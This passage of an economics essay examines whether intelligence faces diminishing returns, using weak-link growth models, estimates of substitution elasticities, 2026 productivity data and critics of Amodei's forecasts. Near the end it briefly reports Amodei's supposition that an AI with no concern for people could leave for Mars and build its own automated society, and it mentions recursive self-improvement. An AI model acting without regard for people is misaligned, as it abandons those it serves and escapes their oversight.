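Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) uses this asymmetry to warn that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. Growth takes off only after nearly all the weak links are fixed, but an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

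The 68 percent figure also shows how extreme a σ of 0.2 is when it applies to every task. Restaurants and bars make up more than 1 percent of American GDP, but if they became a tenth as productive, people would cook at home, and the country would not lose two thirds of its output. A tenfold fall in the productivity of power stations might come closer to causing such a loss. Some tasks are weak links and others are easy to do without, and a single σ cannot represent both. If the tasks that resist automation are mostly easy to do without, they will limit growth much less than the model implies.

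### Can the past reveal σ?

Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The preferred average in one review of many such studies is 0.3, and individual estimates run up to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits, because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The argument is sound within their model, but the figures come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, which is also the weakness of the figure Kording and Marinescu borrow.

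*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to a more optimistic estimate of AI's effect on growth, explains why σ might fall. Supply chains have many stages, each with its own elasticity. When work that people can do remotely becomes very abundant, the stages that cannot use more of it matter more, and the whole chain behaves as though σ had fallen. But σ could also rise over a longer period, as inventors design products that need less of whatever is scarce. Past data cannot show which effect would be larger.

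The other evidence comes from computers, where Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity σ below one would produce a falling share, because cheaper computing then reduces total spending on it. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) describes the share as broadly constant for decades, which would put σ close to one.

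If σ were 0.3, a tenfold drop in the price of computing should cut its share of income about fivefold, from 4.3 percent to below 1. The price fell by much more than that, yet the share fell by less than a third. Either σ is close to one, or firms gave computers new tasks fast enough to offset most of the expected fall. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes the second explanation, which is plausible because people now use computers to hail taxis and find partners. But we cannot tell from the income share alone which explanation is right.

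### Bottlenecks within research

Amodei's hope for a compressed century depends more on automating discovery than on automating today's work. Ben Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, argued in 2025 that weak links limit discovery too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes his argument as saying that Baumol's cost disease also operates inside a laboratory. If some steps of research are hard to improve, they become bottlenecks, and AI speeds up the production of ideas much less than its performance on the other steps would suggest.

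The formula for infinite productivity also applies to research, with s as a share of research costs. If AI makes half of a research programme free and instant, the programme produces a third more when σ is 0.3 and twice as much when σ is 0.5. This is the earlier argument about clinical trials and cell cultures in a form that economists can put into a growth model, and it shows why automating most of research does not guarantee explosive growth.

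The strength of the argument varies by field. Mathematics in 2026 had almost no slow steps left once models could find and check proofs, so s was close to one. The collider alone is a large part of the cost of particle physics. An average across all research hides these differences. A few fields with almost no bottlenecks could produce better tools for the rest.

Growth may also explode despite bottlenecks if automation keeps removing them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model with a network of fields, in which growth can still explode if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from automated tasks helps firms automate others. Even when automation eventually becomes complete, people's share of tasks shrinks very slowly, as a power of time. For example, if it halves between year 10 and year 20, it does not halve again until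 year 40. Growth still explodes as the economy accumulates machines, while wages stagnate.

### Digital workers and general-purpose robots

Some critics accept weak links but doubt that the future will resemble the data. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January version, Dominic Coey (2026) notes that that version's basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier, and suggests several changes.

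One possible change to the model is to let inventors target bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea makes machines better at all tasks by the same percentage. In practice, if nursing became the last expensive job in the economy, companies would spend heavily on automating it. But employers have always had this incentive, as nurses have been expensive for a long time, and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Directed research would speed up automation only if AI made that research much more effective than it used to be.

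Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a third input that accumulates through investment in AI and does not depend on population growth. In the equation for a single task, they would add to the output of machines and people. Because companies could copy them freely, they would relieve any cognitive bottleneck, but they would not help with tasks that require physical labor. The gain therefore depends on how many of the remaining weak links are cognitive.

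Coey's doubt about research is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti keep λ and φ at values fitted to human scientists, but an AI that recalls and combines all earlier work might find new ideas more easily. If φ rose only from −2 to −1, ideas would still get harder to find, yet Φ in the cautious calibration would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the range where growth becomes explosive. Coey adds that the model has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves everything else. He concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

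The blogger Peter McCluskey goes further in Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because he thinks robots will match a typical human at general labour around the end of this decade. He reads Jones and Tonetti's cautious calibration as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. Their examples of tasks likely to stay with people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

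He points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show any effect of AI that learns many kinds of task. But his main evidence for faster automation is METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete on a computer, and he extends the trend to physical work without similar measurements. Charles Jones's slides give a contrary example. A driverless car won a desert race in 2005, and more than twenty years later driverless cars still make up only a tiny fraction of traffic.

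McCluskey also claims that σ hardly matters once the weak links are no longer human. He expects growth to still be limited after 2030, but by things like energy supply. This changes the forecast because the number of workers grows by about 1 percent a year regardless of investment, whereas people can build more power stations. If the scarcest input doubled every two years, growth would be over 40 percent a year even with a σ near zero. But σ still determines how much a shortage of the slowest input reduces output. The amount of land is fixed, and permission to build on it can take years. So McCluskey is right that replacing human weak links would loosen the limit on growth, but growth would then depend on how fast the slowest remaining input could expand.

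A permanent human weak link could also slow measured growth without causing much hardship. Suppose robots make food, houses and medicines almost free, and people spend most of their income on live sport and human teachers. Most people would probably call the change enormous, but GDP growth would be low because statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That baseline lies between Jones and Tonetti's two calibrations. They add that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Charles Jones has worked for Anthropic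 since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, but the company approached him only after he had finished his article, according to a note in the article's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026).

### What the 2026 figures can and cannot settle

AI's effect on the American economy is still hard to detect in aggregate data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe a boom in data-centre construction and fast-growing use of AI, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. They find only small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses were using AI.

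Profits show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. But profits are a poor measure of AI's value, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs with the same tool, competition passes most of the saving to customers.

Productivity statistics depend heavily on the method. According to Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, American output per hour grew at a 1.8 percent annual rate in the last quarter of 2025. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew only 0.2 percent over the year. Frey takes the lower figure as a sign that nothing big is happening. But the first figure covers a quarter rather than a year, and both predate the models of 2026.

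These figures do count against one version of the fast calibration, in which the economy grows 4.2 percent a year from about 2020. That did not happen, so machines across the economy had not begun to improve like computers by then. They could still start later, and until they did, growth would look much the same as in the cautious calibration.

Economy-wide totals can't yet be used to estimate σ either, because its value makes little difference to output until a large part of the economy has changed. Suppose AI has doubled productivity in tasks worth 2 percent of GDP. If no workers move, output rises by 0.7 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 1.2 percent if it is 0.75. Spread over three years, the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, far smaller than the gap between Frey's two measures. When a third of the economy becomes infinitely productive, the same two values of σ give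 gains of 19 and 238 percent.

The rate of automation could give an earlier answer. In Jones and Tonetti's data, private business automates about 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry about 4.2 percent. Over five years, that is 8 percent of the remaining tasks at the slower rate and 19 percent at the faster one. Researchers could probably tell the two rates apart well before the difference appeared in GDP if they chose a fixed list of tasks now, including physical ones, and visited workplaces each year to see who or what was doing them.

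## Do the five factors form one coherent framework?

A growth model treats all slow tasks alike, whether the delay comes from dividing cells, a planning office or a shortage of electricians. Amodei's list separates these causes. The separation is useful only if the causes lead to different returns to intelligence, so the table compares those returns across the nine cases.

| Case | Main limit | How progress responds to more intelligence | Can intelligence loosen the limit? |
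|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Fixed physical capacity | Rises to a ceiling if σ is below one | Yes, if it can build machines that need no workers |
| Mathematics | Good questions and human understanding | No ceiling in sight | Yes for checking proofs, less clearly for understanding them |
| AI research | Compute for experiments | With or without a ceiling, depending on an unknown σ | Partly, by learning more from small experiments |
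| Chips and power | Queues for turbines and factory equipment | Slow at first, then faster, with a distant physical ceiling | Yes for the queues, no for physical law |
| Drug development | Recruiting and following patients | A floor on the time to the first new drug | Partly, through early measurements that predict later results |
| Particle physics | Recorded collisions | A ceiling on what each dataset can reveal | Only for future data |
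| Weather | Growth of small errors | Roughly a logarithm, perhaps with a final limit | Hardly, though better models can get closer to it |
| Driverless cars | Permission, and rare situations on the road | A step when permission comes | Often, by making the cars safer |
| Whole economy | The slowest essential tasks | Slow growth, then a sharp rise if the last weak links go | Yes, but nobody knows how fast |

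The main limit can also change. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and compute as inputs to AI research that could run short as AI improves, weakening the feedback loop.

The term "marginal return" suits some of these shapes better than others. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of accuracy adds about the same number of days to a forecast, so it always makes sense to ask what the next improvement is worth. With a step, a small improvement usually has no benefit. If Waymo's cars made 10 percent fewer mistakes around traffic cones, California would probably still keep them off its freeways. A later improvement, perhaps no larger, would then open all of them at once. In a case like this, it is more useful to ask how much more improvement is needed to reach the step.

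If developing a drug takes some minimum time, the answer to Amodei's question depends on what is measured. Once research is nearly instant, more intelligence hardly makes the first drug arrive sooner, but it can still greatly increase the number of drugs that follow.

### Limits that nobody can buy more of

Amodei introduces his list by discussing factors of production, which a firm can use more or less of. Of his five factors, only data fits this description easily, along with the hardware and materials he includes under the speed of the outside world. A laboratory can't make the atmosphere less chaotic or raise the speed of light. An economist would put the other limits in different parts of a model. Chaos affects how measurements turn into forecasts, physical law limits how much anyone can get from given inputs, legal requirements rule out some methods, and waiting times delay the output.

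This objection is correct, but it weakens the framework only a little. Amodei describes his list as factors that "limit or are complementary to intelligence", so he did not claim that all five are inputs. Economists can also value a limit that has no market price by estimating its shadow price, which is the gain from loosening the limit slightly. For a drug trial, that gain could be the extra patients the drug would help if the trial ended a month sooner. A health ministry could compare it with what the money needed to shorten the trial would achieve in a laboratory.

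Shadow prices make rules, queues and waiting times comparable with ordinary inputs, but they don't help with physical law, because nobody can loosen it even slightly. Physical law and chaos are better treated as facts about a task, and the other three factors as things that money, effort or persuasion might change.

A more serious gap is that Amodei asks about one task at a time. In a paper that Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that automating one task changes the return to automating others. When a machine takes over one task, workers can spend more time on the rest, and their pay can rise because the remaining tasks have become the bottleneck. A company that scored each task separately and added up the scores would therefore misjudge what AI could do for it. Similarly, halving the length of drug trials is worth more once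 research is fast.

### Better minds, faster minds and more copies

Intelligence has no agreed unit, and whether returns diminish can depend on the unit chosen. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports that in chess, exponentially more computing power seems to bring only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. A hundred times as much computing power then adds about 400 points, which gives the program odds of roughly 10 to 1 against its earlier version. For the same games, returns diminish when measured against computing power, because a hundredfold increase improves the odds only tenfold, but the odds grow exponentially with the rating.

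Some conclusions hold whatever scale is used to measure intelligence. If output has a ceiling, stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change it. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in AI research doesn't depend on the scale either. Suppose researchers adopted a new scale that doubled the percentage gain recorded for every improvement in a model. Better algorithms would seem to raise capabilities by twice as much, but each percent of capability would seem to help research half as much, so the feedback between capabilities and research would be equally strong. "Diminishing returns", however, means little unless we know what the returns are measured against.

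Better minds, faster minds and more copies also have different returns. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with a week of thinking and a week of waiting, so it takes 20 weeks. An AI that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 11 weeks, and one that thinks infinitely fast finishes in ten. Ten copies at the original speed can complete ten such projects in 20 weeks, but they can't finish any one of them sooner. A better mind that designs more informative experiments might need only five rounds, so it would match the infinitely fast AI's ten weeks while thinking at the original speed.

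Amodei assumes that scientists must repeat experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He adds in a footnote that AI may choose its experiments better and learn more from the first round. The number of rounds therefore depends partly on how intelligent the experimenter is, and nobody knows the minimum.

Some evidence suggests that adding more minds helps less than adding time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves online and voted on them. Yudkowsky notes that together they played far better than their best individual members, but they still lost. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading their discussion, which he concedes weakens the example considerably. He also has the impression that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, though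 he admits he knows few fields well. AI copies might work together better than people do, because one copy could pass on everything it had worked out instead of summarizing it in a forum post.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to tell whether thinking or equipment is scarce. Many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that instruments are not what limits them. Telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, and he expects that thinking twice as fast would only leave astronomers more frustrated about telescope time. Amodei could count the laboratories that close at night as another sign of high returns to intelligence. But the test is misleading in biology, because cells keep dividing after the researchers go home, and a laboratory that closes at night may still be limited by how fast they divide.

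### What would count against the framework?

Amodei's framework doesn't predict whether a given limit will hold back progress, because it fits either outcome. If the limit does, he can call it a short-run constraint, and if it doesn't, he can say that intelligence found a way around it.

Economists have a more precise version of the same idea. In 1947 Paul Samuelson adapted a principle from the chemist Henry Le Chatelier to explain why people respond more to a price change when they have longer to adjust. When petrol becomes more expensive, drivers first make fewer trips and later buy smaller cars, so they cut their petrol use more in the long run. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended the result to large price changes, which matters here because the price of AI is falling by so much.

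Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, proved a much more general version of the principle. It requires that a smaller adjustment never cost more than a larger one in the same direction, and that the choices reinforce one another. The principle can fail if two inputs change from complements to substitutes as the price falls. That is a real possibility with AI, since Amodei's example of farm machinery involves such a change.

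If the principle applies to AI, laboratories should use more intelligence per hour of experiment ten years after a given fall in its price than one year after. Estimates of σ in the CES function should therefore be higher over longer periods. If researchers measured σ over one, five and ten years and found no increase, they would have evidence against Amodei's claim that limits loosen with time.

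Evidence from manufacturing and trade supports the general pattern. In *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, Peter and Ruane studied how Indian factories responded to permanent tariff cuts in the early 1990s. They found that σ between eight broad types of material was well above one in the long run but much lower over shorter periods. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) attributes this kind of difference to the time producers need to change their methods, re-equip and approve new suppliers. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) cites evidence that σ can stay near zero for considerable periods.

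Peter and Ruane also found an elasticity below one between energy, materials and services. A factory can learn to replace steel with plastic, but not electricity with plastic. If intelligence is like one material among several, its users should eventually find ways around most shortages, but if it is more like materials as a whole, some bottlenecks will remain even in the long run.

The Le Chatelier principle implies that σ rises over time, but not how quickly. Dekel and colleagues treat speed as a separate question, but for Amodei it is the key one. Suppose that intelligence earns half of all income and that σ rises from 0.2 in the first year to 0.6 in the tenth. The principle would hold, but the ceiling on output would rise only from 1.2 to 2.8 times present output. The ceiling would disappear within Amodei's window only if σ reached one or AI expanded the scarce inputs themselves.

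A fair test would specify a limit, how much it should loosen, and by what date. Proof checking would have passed such a test within months in 2026, while patient recruitment would have failed one in 2025, when it took longer than the year before. But Amodei could reasonably reply that his window opens only when powerful AI arrives. The models of late 2026 prove famous theorems, yet they complete fewer than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, so people can disagree about whether the window has opened. Unless forecasters agree on a starting date, they can always explain a missed deadline by saying that the window opened later.

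### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Amodei calls his tenfold speed-up in biology a guess. The framework explains part of his reasoning because it accounts for the delay before any speed-up begins, as with the first AI-discovered drug. If the first of ten years passes at the normal pace, a tenfold speed-up afterward brings 91 years' worth of progress over the decade, and a hundredfold speed-up brings 901. But the framework doesn't determine how large the speed-up should be, so Amodei has to supply that himself, and he considers scenarios ranging from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold.

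Some of his health forecasts extend past trends, which is a reasonable way to guess but doesn't use the five factors. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, from which he infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 87 percent in 100 years, but the 95 percent reduction he thinks possible would take 148 years. His lifespan forecast extends the last century's rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75. He acknowledges that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

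Amodei's best defence is that any forecast about an unprecedented technology needs some judgement, and that he is open about his. Separating the delay from the speed-up also helps people see which of the two they disagree about. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly concludes that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This supports Amodei only weakly, because it also rests on assumptions, including a σ of one between thinking and physical research inputs. With a lower σ, the same growth in AI research would bring less progress.

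### General purpose technologies and weak links

Amodei's seventh footnote refers to research on general purpose technologies and intangible investment. He does not mention the weak-link models, although they deal directly with what limits output when one input becomes abundant.

A general purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads people to invent other things that make it more useful. To benefit from it, companies have to train staff, rewrite software and reorganize their work. Economists call this spending intangible investment, and official statistics miss much of it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how the omission distorts productivity figures.

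Suppose a company moves ten of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall by a tenth, and measured productivity falls with them, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Two years later, all 100 employees are serving customers again and sales are 20 percent above their original level. Measured productivity jumps, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made the increase possible. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

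Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting intangible investment in research, software and computer hardware would have put productivity 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small then. A J-curve could help explain why AI has barely affected the productivity statistics of 2026, though those statistics are also consistent with AI having done little to raise productivity.

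This research explains where complementary factors come from. An air force can buy planes, but a hospital that wants to use AI well has to work out a new way of running itself, which intelligence can help with. But the research gives no general rule for which limits will remain once companies have reorganized.

Weak-link models provide a way to add up the effects, which Amodei and the J-curve research both lack. With σ and each task's share of income, an economist can calculate how much total output rises when some tasks become almost free, and what happens to wages. But these models don't explain why a particular task is slow. In a growth model, a task that people will still do in 2050 is simply one that machines do badly. Forecasters can use Amodei's list to separate delays that better methods could shorten from those that physics makes unavoidable, which they need to do to judge whether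 automation will continue at its past rate.

Jones and Tonetti allow for ways around a limit. The tasks in their model are fixed, but inventors can find new procedures for them, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough and then a satellite-guided tractor. A test on cells that replaces an animal experiment would count as a new procedure. McCluskey, on Bayesian Investor, criticizes the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose it partly because every task in their model is essential, so adding new ones could reduce output. Their model therefore has no simple way to represent an invention that makes a task unnecessary, such as a vaccine that removes the need to nurse people through a disease. Some of Amodei's most hopeful examples are of this kind.

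### Could poor countries grow by 20 percent a year?

Amodei thinks his "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person for sub-Saharan Africa, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, compared with about $13,000 in China today. But he applies the 20 percent to total output, so if the region's population keeps growing by about 2.5 percent a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 in ten years.

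The comparison with the United States is less accurate. A country would need to start at about $12,100 per person to reach, within ten years, the $75,000 he gives for the United States. India, starting at roughly $2,700, would reach about $17,000.

Weak-link models allow growth this fast because a poor country can copy what richer ones already do. Suppose output depends on ten equally important tasks with a σ of 0.5. The country has a productivity of 1 in eight of them but only 0.1 in the other two, say electricity supply and the courts. Raising those two to 1 would multiply output by 2.8 without any new technology. If AI instead made the other eight infinitely productive, output would rise by only 40 percent.

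Growth of 20 percent a year for ten years multiplies output by 6.2. To reach that, electricity and the courts would have to improve by about 16 percent a year, even if the eight stronger tasks were infinitely productive. Amodei's scenario is consistent with a weak-link model only if the weakest parts of the economy improve almost as fast as the whole. He recognizes that corruption and weak institutions are among the hardest problems, and these parts would be the hardest for AI to change from outside.

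East Asia's rapid growth, which Amodei credits to a few well-chosen policies, seems to contradict this. Peter and Ruane (2018) explain that a government can concentrate on a few sectors if industries can easily replace one input with another, but needs a "big push" on all sectors together if they cannot. Trade helps reconcile the two views. A country that exports shirts can import the machines it makes badly, and replacing one country's steel with another's is much easier than doing without steel. But it can't import most of its roads or a reliable court system. The East Asian governments got around many weak links through trade, and they still had to build roads and power stations at home.

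Amodei expects half of the 20 percent to come from better economic decisions. Peter and Ruane's *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* estimates that poor allocation of materials and other intermediate inputs, which such decisions might improve, reduces output by 28 percent. Correcting all of this would raise output by 39 percent, which is about three and a half years of growth at 10 percent. A country can make this gain only once, so sustaining the rate for a decade would take several more improvements of similar size.

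### Critics on both sides

Yudkowsky asked about returns to intelligence in a 2013 report, eleven years before Amodei's essay. The report deals mainly with how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky likens an intelligence explosion to a reaction with k much greater than one.

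He also anticipated much of Amodei's framework. After reviewing evidence from chess programs, human evolution and computer chips, he concluded that no "single grand law" describes the returns to thinking. He wrote that instruments limit particle physics, while the speed of thought limits mathematics. He argued that investment would flow to whatever was scarce, but warned that better instruments take longer to build than better software.

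Yudkowsky expected AI to overcome some limits much faster than Amodei does. He thought that if an AI could work out the shapes of proteins by reasoning alone, machines built from individual molecules would probably follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020, but nobody has built such machines in the six years since. This is only mild evidence that solving one problem leaves other limits in place, because AlphaFold just predicts shapes, while Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligence that would go on to design the machines.

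Other critics, such as Cowen on Marginal Revolution, think Amodei expects too much. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, questions whether ideas are scarce at all. Its *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* relies on research by Teresa Fort and others, who found that American companies get at least as many ideas from each dollar of research as they used to, and turn them into growth about as well. Something that affects all companies has lowered their growth, and EIG suggests the slower spread of ideas between firms, slower growth in the number of workers, and political lobbying by large companies as causes.

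Fort's finding conflicts with Bloom's, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei than EIG implies. If each idea still adds as much to a company's growth as before, more ideas should bring more growth, though from a lower base. The main difficulty is that a company can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so ideas could be as valuable as ever to the companies that have them while adding less to the whole economy.

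Other critics think Amodei underrates minds far above the human level. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that his forecasts make sense only if he doubts that vast differences in intelligence can get around apparent bottlenecks quickly. Several readers replied that a country of geniuses is already a superintelligence by the usual definitions, and that he just expects less from it. One quoted his interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, in which Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would achieve much more in biology than 100 million geniuses. He said that chess and go reward intelligence far beyond the human level, but that the real world has "a lot of limiters".

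His critics argue that much better minds must be possible, because human ability varies enormously even though all human brains are small and use little energy. This argument is persuasive about how intelligent a mind could be, but it does not show how much more such a mind could learn from the same data. Another reader asked why a superintelligence would need experiments when the laws of physics fit on a postcard. Others answered that the laws describe how things change but not what exists to begin with, so nobody could work out a dog's anatomy from them without some information about dogs.

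Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to imagining a country of geniuses whose intelligence stays fixed. He expects it to start improving itself immediately and soon solve robotics, so he thinks it makes little sense to ask what it would do at the same level for several years. How much this objection matters depends on how progress scales with intelligence. If progress rises with the logarithm of intelligence, an AI that doubles its intelligence every month adds the same amount of progress each month, despite diminishing returns. If there is a ceiling, further doublings add almost nothing unless the AI uses them to raise the ceiling.

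Amodei also told Douthat that an AI with no concern for people could go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. He is interested in how fast AI can improve human society in a "human and humane way", and he thinks there is a maximum rate. Part of this limit therefore comes from his choice of goal, and another developer with the same technology could choose a different one.
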